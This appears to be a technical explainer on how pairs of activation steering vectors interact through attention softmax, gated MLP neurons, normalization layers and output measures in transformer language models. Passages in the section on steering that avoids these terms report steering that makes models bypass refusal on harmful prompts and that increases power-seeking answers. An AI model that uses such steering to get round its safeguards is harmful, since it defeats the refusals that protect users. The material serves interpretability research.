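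Additivity holds in the middle row only by coincidence. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the step from −3 to 0 raises the weight exactly as much as the step from 0 to 3. With pushes of 1 instead of 3, the effects are 0.072 each and 0.222 together, so additivity fails. Even in the middle row, the slope's prediction is less than a third of the true effect.

For pushes of size δ₁ and δ₂, the leading interaction term is δ₁δ₂ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). It is positive when the weight p is below one half, negative when p is above one half, and zero at one half. In the last row this term is zero, so the whole −0.408 comes from higher-order terms, and a Hessian-vector product at the unsteered activation would capture none of it.

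When the attention weight is very small, the sigmoid is almost an exponential, and a push of δ to the score multiplies the weight by about e^δ. The interaction between two equal pushes is then about (e^δ − 1)/2 times the sum of their separate effects, which is 5% for δ = 0.1, 17% for δ = 0.3 and 86% for δ = 1. The effects therefore nearly add only when δ is well below 1. Because δ is a change in the score, the steering coefficient needed to produce a given δ depends on the head, the vector and the prompt.

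The effects do add on one scale, the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights. Torop and colleagues show that adding a vector to the queries multiplies the ratio of any two weights by an exponential factor. Adding two such vectors multiplies the ratio by both factors, so their shifts in the log ratio add. But the head's output depends on the weights themselves, where the effects no longer add.

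### When a small weight becomes a large one

A key with a small weight p needs a score increase of log((1 − p)/p), or about log(1/p), to reach a weight of one half. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, bound the weight on either side of this threshold. If the increase falls short of log(1/p) by t, the weight is at most roughly 1/(1 + eᵗ). If it exceeds log(1/p) by t, the weight is at least 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For p = 0.001 the threshold is 6.9, so an increase of 4.9 leaves the weight at about 0.12, and one of 8.9 raises it to 0.88. Two vectors that each raise the score by 4.5 would have little effect separately, but together they would give the key most of the head's attention.

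Weights this small are common. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that in contexts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens held 80% of the attention. The remaining 220 or so share the other 20%, about 0.1% each. One of them alone needs a score increase of about 7 to take half the weight. But if steering raises all of their scores by the same amount, they behave like one key with a weight of 0.2, and an increase of only 1.4 gives them half the weight together.

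Luo and colleagues observed shifts of this kind when they added steering vectors to the queries of Llama 3.1 8B. As the coefficient grew, more attention moved from the few heavily weighted tokens to the many lightly weighted ones. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking answers generated a complaint that a math problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

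Saturation also makes the response depend on the sign of the coefficient. From a score of −4, a push of +3 raises the weight by 0.251, while a push of −3 lowers it by only 0.017 because the weight is already near zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz report a result that fits this pattern. They trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B so that copying its component from one movie review to another would change the predicted sentiment. For reviews of one polarity, the intervention increased attention from the last word to the verb, and this increase accounted for most of its effect. For the opposite polarity, the intervention reduced that attention and changed the answer only 3% as much as swapping the whole review did.

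### Weights multiplied by steered values

The last product is between weights and values. If u changes the weights by Δpⱼ and v changes the values by Δyⱼ, the joint output contains an extra term

Σⱼ Δpⱼ Δyⱼ

that neither run produces alone. When v changes every value by the same vector, this term is zero, because the weights always sum to one and the changes in them cancel. The added vector then reaches the head's output unaltered, whatever the weights are.

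When v is present at only some positions, the interaction equals the change in the total weight on those positions, multiplied by βVv. Suppose v adds 2 units to the value at one position, and u raises the weight on that position from 0.018 to 0.269. Then v adds 0.036 to the output alone and 0.538 with u present, about fifteen times as much. If both vectors change weights and values, there is one such term for each pairing of one vector's effect on the weights with the other's effect on the values.

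The values also determine whether a change in the attention weights affects the head's output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives the slope of that output with respect to the score at position j as pⱼ(yⱼ − ȳ), where pⱼ is the attention weight, yⱼ is the value at that position, and ȳ is the weighted average of the values. Moving attention to a position therefore has no effect if its value equals the average.

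Differentiating once more gives the leading interaction. Let mⱼ = Qu·kⱼ/√d and nⱼ = Qv·kⱼ/√d be the score shifts per unit of coefficient, and let m̄ and n̄ be their weighted averages. When both vectors are present at every position, and still ignoring normalization and rotary embeddings, the interaction in the head's output is

αβ Σⱼ pⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)(nⱼ − n̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) + higher terms

The interaction is large only if both vectors shift the scores of the same keys away from the average and those keys have unusual values. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the leading interaction is close to zero, because that position almost entirely determines the average and the others have almost no weight. *Echo* (2026) derives the corresponding first-order result, that concentrated attention suppresses the gradient with respect to the query. So a saturated head can seem unimportant when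 judged by first and second derivatives but still respond strongly to a large enough intervention.

### How saturation misleads gradients

This problem appeared early in work on attribution patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared the method's predicted effects with those of real patches and found that the method ranked many important queries and keys far too low. In Pythia-12B, many of these missed components caused a large change in some attention weight when actually patched. The gradient was too small to predict the change because the head was saturated on the original prompt. For the sigmoid, a key with a score of 4 has a weight of 0.982. If a patch lowers its score by 6, the slope predicts that the weight will fall by 0.106, but it actually falls by 0.863.

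The remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and linearize only what follows. For each patched query or key, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights and estimate the effect as

Σⱼ (pⱼ after the patch − pⱼ before) × ∂F/∂pⱼ

Correcting the keys naively takes computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. The paper's faster method reduces this to the square, so correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In the Pythia-12B example, the correction removed most of the misses. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects, a second cause of misses, needed a separate fix.

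The same calculation would work for a pair of steering vectors. Computing a head's attention weights for all four combinations (neither vector, u, v and both) captures the softmax interaction exactly, and the gradient then converts that interaction into an effect on F. The calculation still misses any curvature after the weights. Zhang and Wang regard this as the main weakness of such local corrections.

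#### When two positions carry the same information

Edin and colleagues study another way in which softmax hides an effect, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the score of either of the first two shifts its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays the same. Removing both changes it. They derive the slope with respect to score j as

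pⱼ Σₖ pₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where gⱼ is the slope of the model's output with respect to weight j. When all the positions with substantial weight have equal g, the slope nearly vanishes, even if the output depends heavily on their combined weight.

The interaction can also be large when the scores are finite. Let the scores be 0, 0 and −4, with the same values as before. Lowering either of the first two scores alone by 6 changes the output by −0.009. Lowering both by 6 changes it by −0.778, more than forty times the sum of the two separate changes. Two steering vectors that each turn attention away from a different copy of the same fact would behave like this.

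To look for self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues took the most influential 1% of attention weights and kept the cases where the positions with weights above 0.01 had nearly equal g. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Because they selected cases where theory predicts an interaction, the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly a typical pair of steering vectors interacts.

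Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, divides the attention scores by 2 during the backward pass, which flattens the softmax. Positions with different values then get more weight, so the gradient no longer vanishes, and GIM approximates the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient does. GIM also assumes that an intervention always disturbs all the interacting scores at once, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge may be false. For weak steering, the ordinary gradient is still the correct slope. GIM finds important components more accurately because it estimates the effect of a larger, joint intervention.

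#### Averaging slopes along a path

A more general remedy for saturation is to average the slope at several points between the original activation and the patched one. For the two pushes from −4 to 2, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points gives an estimated change of 0.904. The true change is 0.863, and using only the starting slope gives an estimate of 0.106.

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that such averages can still place too many points in flat regions. For one connection in a model doing a name-completion task, they found the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the output towards its value on the other prompt. The resulting circuits, which are sets of connections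 meant to account for a behavior, reproduced the full model's behavior up to 17.7% better than those of earlier methods. Their definition of saturation covers any flat region of the measure, whether or not attention causes it.

The straight path has an advantage for steering because the residual stream at the steered layer moves along the line h + αu as the coefficient α grows. Points off that line correspond to other interventions. The average slope at points along the line, multiplied by the line's length, converges to the exact effect as the number of points grows. Flat regions cause no error in that limit because the output barely changes there.

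### Steering that avoids these terms

Holding the attention weights fixed removes all three sources of interaction. The scores and softmax then have no effect, and each head's output is a fixed weighted sum of values. Any interaction that remains must come from the MLPs, normalization or the output measure. Measuring the interaction once with the attention weights free and once with them fixed therefore shows how much they contribute.

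Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, froze attention weights while steering refusal with one vector at a time in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Before generating each token, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights, and used these in the steered run. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance on average, compared with 64% when they froze the values instead. On harmful prompts, the share of answers that bypassed refusal fell from 80–85% to 70–74% with frozen attention weights and to 6–33% with frozen values.

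The vector's direct contribution through a head's values is the same for every prompt, apart from rescaling by normalization. Removing only this contribution reduced the effect by 47%, so much of the effect passes through a path on which two vectors would add if normalization stayed fixed. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every position, including the prompt, and many of the score terms cancel in that set-up. They tested only refusal, and they measured how much of a single vector's effect depends on attention weights, so two vectors could still interact through those weights.

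The results of Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that the way a vector is made also affects how much it works through changes in attention. Across 18,221 sites in six small models, patching the whole activation kept 90% of its total effect when they froze attention, while directions trained to produce the intended answer kept 61%. Training for a larger effect can produce directions that change attention even where the natural difference between two prompts would not. Combining such vectors probably calls for more caution.

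Another option is to add the vectors only to the values, at every position. Within each steered head, their contributions then pass directly to the output and add exactly, though they can still interact in later layers. Torop and colleagues found this method effective. On a scale from 1 to 4, it raised the power-seeking of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.83 to 2.98, compared with 2.49 for ordinary steering of the residual stream. Steering the queries as well raised it to 3.11.

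Adding the vectors only to the queries removes the αβ term from the scores, but the scores still pass through softmax. Luo and colleagues tried to remove the softmax response as well by deleting the parts of a query vector that change some scores more than others. This destroyed most of the steering effect, even when the deleted directions covered only 20% of the variation among keys. They had more success deleting only the parts that move attention between heavily and lightly weighted tokens, in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. This raised the steered Llama model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 22.5% to 66.6%, compared with 75.2% without steering, and the vectors kept over 95% of their intended effect. Luo and colleagues didn't test pairs of vectors, but the deleted parts can shift hundreds of small weights at once, so removing them should also reduce interactions.

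## MLP gates and normalization layers

Even with the attention weights frozen, two vectors can interact in the MLPs and normalization layers inside the blocks. Each MLP applies a nonlinear function to its inputs and, in most current models, also multiplies pairs of them. Each normalization layer divides the residual stream by a number that depends on every entry, so adding anything to the stream changes the scale of everything else in it.

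### Neurons with one input

In GPT-2 and other older models, an MLP neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalized stream. It applies an activation function to the result, z, multiplies its output weights by the function's output, and adds the product to the stream. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, returns zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

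ReLU is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise, so two vectors interact in a ReLU neuron only if at least one of the steered runs moves z across zero. From z = −1, a push of 1 leaves the output at zero, but two such pushes raise it to 1. From z = 1, a push of −1 lowers the output by 1, and a second such push has no further effect. The interaction is +1 in both cases. Pushes in opposite directions give a negative interaction or none.

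Two steering vectors interact abruptly in a single ReLU neuron but gradually across a whole layer. Suppose 1,000 neurons have inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5, and each vector raises every input by 0.1. The vectors interact only in neurons whose inputs start between −0.2 and 0. There are about 20 of these, contributing 0.05 each on average, for a total of 1. If each vector instead raises every input by 0.2, about 40 neurons contribute 0.1 each on average, for a total of 4. Doubling the strength quadruples the interaction, as in a smooth model. In a real layer, the neurons' output weights point in different directions, so many of these contributions cancel.

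GELU curves most sharply around zero. From z = 0, two pushes of 0.1 have an interaction equal to 7% of their summed effects. With pushes ten times larger, the share rises only to 16%, because GELU is nearly straight that far from zero. From z = 3, where the neuron is already fully active, two pushes of 1 have an interaction of only 0.2%.

### Gated neurons

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use SwiGLU neurons, and Gemma models use the closely related GeGLU. These neurons have two inputs. The gate input g and the second signal s are dot products of the normalized stream with two different weight vectors, and the neuron's activation is

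Swish(g) × s, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

GeGLU uses GELU instead of Swish. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared these designs at equal parameter counts. Held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. A version that multiplies g by s with no activation function reached 1.648. Multiplication alone gave about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, so trained models probably make real use of the product. Shazeer credited the improvement to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

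The product also makes steering vectors interact. A SwiGLU neuron with g = 0 and s = 1 has zero activation. Vector u raises g to 2, and vector v raises s to 2. The table shows the change in the activation, then repeats the calculation with a tenth of each increase.

| | Full pushes | One tenth of each push |
|---|---|---|
| u alone | 1.76 | 0.110 |
| v alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 3.52 | 0.121 |
| Interaction | 1.76 | 0.011 |
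| Share of summed effects | 100% | 10% |

On its own, v has no effect at either strength because Swish(0) is zero, which makes the product zero. A search that tested vectors one at a time would discard v, even though adding it to u doubles the result.

In this example u moves only g and v moves only s, so v multiplies u's effect by the ratio of the new s to the old one. That ratio depends on the size of v's push relative to the starting value of s, not on the size of u's push, so weakening u alone would leave the interaction's share unchanged. If s starts at 0.1, a push of 0.1 from v doubles u's effect. If s starts at −1, a push of 1 brings it to zero and cancels u's effect. Because s varies between prompts, the same two vectors can reinforce each other on one prompt and cancel on another.

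Most steering vectors move both inputs of most neurons. Let u change g by g_u and s by s_u per unit of coefficient, and let v change them by g_v and s_v. Ignoring normalization for now, the leading interaction in the activation is

αβ [Swish′(g)(g_u s_v + g_v s_u) + Swish″(g) s g_u g_v]

The terms with Swish′ come from multiplying one vector's change to the gate by the other's change to the signal. The Swish″ term comes from the gate's curvature and corresponds to the GELU interaction.

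*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the first-order effect of a small change to the stream, which is what remains when all of this is negligible. The change affects the neuron along a gated path, Swish′(g) s Δg, and an un-gated path, Swish(g) Δs. Both are linear, so the contributions of two vectors add. For the neuron in the table, the sum of these two terms is 1 for the full pushes together and 0.1 for the small ones, while the true joint effects are 3.52 and 0.121. Such errors can't be dismissed in advance, because the MLPs are a large part of the computation. In a Llama 3.2 model, Adila and colleagues found that the norm of the MLP output was 40–70% of the norm of the whole block's output, depending on the layer.

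#### What the two inputs represent

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 models by comparing their weight vectors. One type, the conditional enrichment neuron, amplifies a direction already in the stream, but only when a different direction opens the gate. In their example, the gate responds to "the next token should be a verb", and the neuron amplifies the direction for the word "review". Vectors for "verb expected" and "review" would interact strongly in this neuron, even if they were perpendicular in the stream.

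Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose gate and signal weights are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking. A steering vector for that concept would probably move both the gate and signal inputs. If both start at zero and the vector raises each by t, the activation is t² / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its slope at t = 0 is zero, and increasing t tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, increases the activation 160-fold, from 0.022 to 3.52. Because the effect isn't proportional to the vector's strength, the effects of this vector and a similar one wouldn't add linearly.

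### Closed and open gates

When g is strongly negative, Swish(g) is nearly flat and close to zero, so the gate is closed. When g is strongly positive, Swish(g) is close to g and the gate is open. Swish has no upper limit on this side, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls the open positive tail. The attention sigmoid instead flattens at both ends.

The next table repeats the full pushes from three starting gate inputs, again with s starting at 1.

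| Starting g | u alone (g + 2) | v alone (s + 1) | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.057 | −0.015 | −0.129 | −0.057 |
| 0 | 1.762 | 0 | 3.523 | 1.762 |
| 6 | 2.012 | 5.985 | 10.009 | 2.012 |

A closed gate suppresses both the separate effects and the interaction. An open gate responds linearly to each input but still multiplies them, so the interaction is larger at g = 6 than at g = 0. Relative to the summed effects, however, the interaction is smaller at g = 6 (25% instead of 100%), because v has a large effect of its own when the gate is open. The effects of two vectors that both move only g would add almost perfectly at g = 6.

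The combined effect differs most from the sum of the separate effects when the vectors switch a neuron on together. Suppose g starts at −6, s stays at 1, and u and v each raise g by 4. Swish dips slightly below zero before it rises, so either vector alone lowers the activation by 0.22, but together they raise it by 1.78. The sum of the separate effects therefore has the wrong sign, and the slopes at the start are too small to indicate the later rise. The separate effects also fail to add when the vectors switch a neuron off. From g = 2, each push of −4 alone lowers the activation by 2.00, but both together lower it by only 1.78.

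Such switches are common only when the pushes are large compared with the usual spread of g, so reducing the coefficients makes fewer neurons switch and makes each change smaller. A neuron's own curvature predicts patching errors poorly, so summing the curvatures of individual neurons still wouldn't predict the interaction in the model's output.

### How normalization dilutes a vector

RMSNorm and LayerNorm are equal when the mean of the entries is zero, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) notes, so one calculation covers both. Leaving out the learned weights and a constant factor, both replace the stream z with

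z / ‖z‖

A normalization layer gives its output a fixed length, so scaling up one vector in the input shrinks what the others contribute to the output, even when the vectors are perpendicular.

Suppose the unsteered stream h has norm 10, and h, u and v are mutually perpendicular. If αu has length a and βv has length b, the component along u after normalization is a / √(100 + a²) when only αu is added and a / √(100 + a² + b²) when both are added.

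| Length of each push | u's component, u alone | u's component, both | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.577 | 18% |

The slope at the start predicts components of 0.2 and 1.0. At length 10, u has therefore diluted itself by 29% before v arrives.

For small pushes, the interaction along u is about −ab²/2000. This term is cubic, so halving both lengths divides it by eight. The mixed second derivative is zero when the three vectors are perpendicular, so a Hessian-vector product at the unsteered activation would not detect the dilution.

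The result changes if v has a component along the stream itself. Writing ĥ for the unit vector along h, r for its norm, and u⊥ and v⊥ for the parts of u and v perpendicular to it, the leading interaction in the normalized vector is

−(αβ/r²) [(ĥ·u) v⊥ + (ĥ·v) u⊥ + (u⊥·v⊥) ĥ]

A push of length 2 perpendicular to the stream cuts u's component by 2%. The same push along h raises the stream's component along h from 10 to 12 and cuts u's component by 16%. Against h, it shrinks the stream and raises u's component by 24%. So the angle between each vector and the stream can matter more than the angle between the two vectors. Removing each vector's component along the average unsteered stream should reduce this part of the interaction, though it may also weaken the intended effect.

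This division affects only the input to the next attention or MLP computation. The vectors continue through the residual stream at full length, and every later block normalizes them again together with whatever earlier blocks have added. The stream's norm usually grows with depth, so the dilution weakens. If the unsteered part reaches a norm of 40 by the last block, two perpendicular pushes of length 10 dilute each other by 3% instead of 18%. The pushes also make up a smaller share of the stream, so their direct effects on the logits are smaller too.

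Changing the divisor in the final normalization rescales all the logits together. A steering vector that favors neither of two answer tokens can therefore still shrink the log-odds between them.

The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but shift all logits by about the same amount. A uniform shift cancels in the softmax, so these neurons affect the probabilities mainly by changing LayerNorm's divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues made versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Replacing the activations of three confidence neurons with their averages raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

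### Very large coefficients

At large enough coefficients, normalization removes the prompt's influence altogether. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a vector v added at every position with coefficient α. The stream after the last block is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the later blocks' contribution. R(α) stays bounded because each block receives only normalized vectors, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows always lie on a fixed ellipsoid, however large the stream's norm becomes. The attention and MLP computations are continuous, so their outputs on this bounded set are also bounded.

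The final normalization ignores overall length, so we can divide the stream by α, for positive α, without changing the result. That leaves v + (h + R(α))/α, and the second part shrinks to zero. The logits therefore approach

LN(v) Wᵀ

where W is the unembedding matrix, or LN(−v) Wᵀ when α is large and negative. Neither expression contains the prompt. With LayerNorm, v must also have some entries that differ from its mean, or subtracting the mean would erase it.

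The approach to this limit can be slow. If h + R(α) has length 50 and is perpendicular to v, a push of length 50 leaves the prompt-dependent part as large as the steered part. A push of length 500 reduces the prompt-dependent part to 10% of the normalized vector's length. Experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues fit this prediction. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". The loss on ordinary text stopped rising at large coefficients, as expected if the output no longer depends on the input.

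Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat only one vector. The extension to two is not in their paper, but it follows from the same argument. Let α = ta and β = tb, with a and b fixed, and let t grow. The sum αu + βv equals t(au + bv), which is a single vector with coefficient t. The logits therefore approach

LN(au + bv) Wᵀ

provided that au + bv meets the same conditions at every position. If it is zero, the vectors cancel exactly and the model runs as if unsteered. Otherwise, only the ratio of the coefficients matters in the limit, and doubling both changes nothing.

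The interaction then approaches a constant that is generally not zero. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm, au and bv are perpendicular and equally long, and the log-odds approach 6 with u alone and 4 with v alone. With both, they approach (6 + 4)/√2 = 7.07. If the unsteered log-odds are −1, the separate effects are 7 and 5, the joint effect is 8.07, and the interaction is 8.07 − (7 + 5) = −3.93.

When α increases and β stays fixed, the logits approach LN(u) Wᵀ with or without v. The additional effect of v therefore falls to zero, and the interaction approaches the negative of v's separate effect. When one vector is much stronger than the other, the weaker one's separate effect is a poor predictor of what it adds to the mixture.

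Normalization also limits the gates, because g and s are dot products with a vector of bounded length and so cannot grow indefinitely. As α rises, each gated neuron in the next MLP approaches a fixed state that depends on v but not on the prompt.

### Is normalization the main source of error?

Nanda found in *Attribution Patching* that the first-order estimate worked well for the outputs of single attention heads in GPT-2 Small but badly for the whole residual stream. He suspected that LayerNorm was the cause, because it makes a change's effect depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream, and replacing the whole stream is a large change. A change in the stream's own direction also leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

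Baroni and colleagues tested this suspicion by removing the nonlinearity. In each LayerNorm of GPT-2 Small, they replaced the standard deviation with its average over many tokens, a fixed number. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so this made the whole layer linear. Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the model, so they removed them one at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 steps in all. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the finished models' loss on filtered text was 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best version with LayerNorm. They also fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact, to separate the effect of removal from that of further training.

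They then ran 480 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the model should name the other person. They replaced the stream before each block, one position at a time, with its value from a prompt with the names in another order. For each replacement, they compared the gradient's estimate with the true change in the normalized logit difference between the two names.

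Removing LayerNorm did not improve accuracy. The absolute error per layer, summed over positions, averaged 0.026 higher than in the control model, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so the average difference is about one standard error from zero.

Making LayerNorm linear did not remove most of the error, so LayerNorm is not a necessary cause of the failure in this setting. Attention and the MLPs are evidently enough to make the first-order estimate fail for whole-stream replacements. Zhang and Wang also describe LayerNorm as close to linear in its normal operating range. However, fine-tuning may have changed how the model does the task, and the evidence comes from one task in a small model with ungated GELU neurons. The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, keeps the finding under a more cautious title.

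The geometry of the replacements may also have made LayerNorm look nearly linear. Suppose a patch replaces one activation with another of equal length whose direction differs by 30°. A linear approximation of the normalization, taken at the original activation, predicts the change perpendicular to that activation exactly. It misses only the change along it, which is 0.13 out of a total change of 0.52. Activations from similar prompts probably do have similar lengths, but a steering vector usually makes the stream longer. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the linear approximation overestimates the added component after normalization by 41%. Normalization could therefore matter more for strong steering than for these patches.

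Changes in LayerNorm's divisor matter for some measurements. Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, treating the final divisor as fixed. The average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero without LayerNorm. Part of that 49% probably reflects the choice of measure, because a small change in the divisor rescales the entire logit, which can be much larger than one head's contribution.

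We can find the source of an interaction in a particular model by extending the method of freezing attention weights. We save the attention weights, the gate values Swish(g) and the normalization divisors from the unsteered run, and reuse them in all four runs. Every later block of a SwiGLU model is then linear apart from constants, so two vectors' effects on the log-odds add exactly. Recomputing only the divisors in each run shows how much interaction normalization creates by itself, and recomputing only the gate values shows the same for the MLPs. These amounts need not sum to the full interaction, because changing a divisor also changes the inputs to the gates.

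## How the choice of output measure changes the answer

Freezing every nonlinearity inside the network makes two steering vectors' effects on the log-odds add exactly, but their effects on a probability still don't add. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the log-odds of the first are −3, and each vector raises them by 2. Either vector alone raises the probability of that answer by 0.22, while both together raise it by 0.68, about one and a half times the sum of the separate effects.

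| Measure of the first answer | Unsteered | Either vector | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | +0.241 |
| Log-probability | −3.049 | −1.313 | −0.313 | −0.735 |
| 1 if it is the likelier answer, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The interaction in the same four runs is zero, positive or negative, depending on the measure. The smooth measures nearly agree when the vectors are weak. If each vector adds only 0.1 to the log-odds, the interaction in probability is 5% of the summed effects. At that strength, the yes-or-no measure doesn't change.

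### Which interactions a change of scale removes

Let L be the log-odds and let the measure be φ(L), where φ is a smooth increasing function. The leading interaction again has one part from the curvature of the measure and one from the network:

αβ [φ″(L) L_u L_v + φ′(L) L_uv]

where L_u and L_v are the slopes of the log-odds along the two vectors and L_uv is their mixed second derivative. Measuring log-odds directly removes the first part but not the second.

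The two terms can also cancel. In the example, the probabilities would add exactly if the joint log-odds were −0.04 instead of 1, but the log-odds would then have an interaction of −1.04. So additive probabilities are not evidence that the vectors act independently in the network.

With only four runs, some increasing function of the measure will make the effects add whenever each vector's effect has the same direction with and without the other vector. Because such a scale is easy to find, a researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, or check that one scale works for many pairs of coefficients. No increasing function will make the effects add if one vector reverses the direction of the other's effect, or if a vector has an effect only alongside the other, as in the gated neuron where v did nothing alone but doubled u's effect.

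### Logits, log-odds and probabilities

Log-odds between two tokens are a natural choice because, apart from the final normalization, each component's output adds a fixed amount to them. Heimersheim and Nanda judge from their experience with patching that most effects are linear and additive in logits. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. A single logit is a less principled measure than the difference between two, because it also changes when all logits shift equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

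Large changes in a token's logit barely change its probability when that probability is near 0 or 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 but raises its probability by less than one percentage point. The log-probability also barely changes in this case because it saturates near 1, although it does change substantially when the probability is near 0.

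The measure can also change which part of a model seems important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on a factual recall task. The ratio used to gauge the importance of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability as the measure and 1.22 with logit difference. When the prompt was corrupted in a different way, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

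Log-odds can also mislead when the model is confidently wrong, because any intervention that damages the model and makes its predictions more uniform will raise the log-odds of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. Such damage would also produce an interaction between two vectors. If each vector halves log-odds of −4, each alone raises them by 2, but together they raise them by only 3.

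The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after the conversion to log-odds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages the logit difference over a test set at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fits a line. Averaging log-odds in this way preserves additivity, but averaging probabilities first does not. Suppose one prompt starts at log-odds of −5 and another at −1, and each of two vectors adds exactly 2 to both. The average probability is 0.138 with no vector, 0.389 with either vector and 0.611 with both. Converting these averages back to log-odds gives an interaction of −0.48, although neither prompt has one.

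### A model with no interaction inside the network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove results about how probabilities respond to steering in an unconstrained features model. This model stores a freely trained vector h for each context and computes the logits as Wh, where W is a matrix. It has no attention, MLPs or normalization, so only the output softmax can make the response nonlinear.

The training data are just as simple. Each token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, all concepts have the same number of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. They also assume that training reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.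 In a small test, gradient descent reached a loss of 1.3318, and the lowest possible loss was about 1.3317.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between contexts of the target concept and other contexts. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. Because the logits are linear in h, steering with coefficient α changes the probability of z from p(z) to

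p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. The logarithm of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities changes by α times the difference of their M values. A second vector, with its own M₂ and coefficient β, changes the exponent to αM₁(z) + βM₂(z), so its effect on that log ratio adds exactly.

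#### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

The slope of a token's probability is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) [M(z) − M̄(α)]

where M̄(α) is the average of M over the steered model's own predictions. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so this average rises steadily with α. Each token's probability rises until M̄(α) reaches its M, then falls. Tokens of the target concept peak later than all others. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest, which fall throughout. The peak's position depends on the context, so the best coefficient for one prompt may be too strong for another.

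This produces large interactions even when the network contributes nothing to them. Suppose the next token is A, B or C, with M values of 0, 2 and 4 respectively for both vectors, and each vector has a coefficient of 1.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Either vector | 0.272 | 0.607 | 0.122 |
| Both | 0.004 | 0.198 | 0.798 |

Either vector alone raises B's probability by about 0.51, but both together raise it by only 0.10, because C then takes most of the probability. The second vector therefore lowers B's probability when the first is already present, so no rescaling of that probability can make the effects add. B's log-odds against all other tokens also rise and then fall, from −2.20 with no vector to 0.43 with one and −1.40 with both. The log ratio of B to A, however, rises by exactly 3 with each added vector. To separate interactions in the network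 from those created by the output softmax, the log-odds must therefore compare two fixed tokens.

#### The probability of a concept

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept always increases with α, following a simpler, roughly sigmoidal curve. Its log-odds grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average outside it, both weighted by the steered probabilities.

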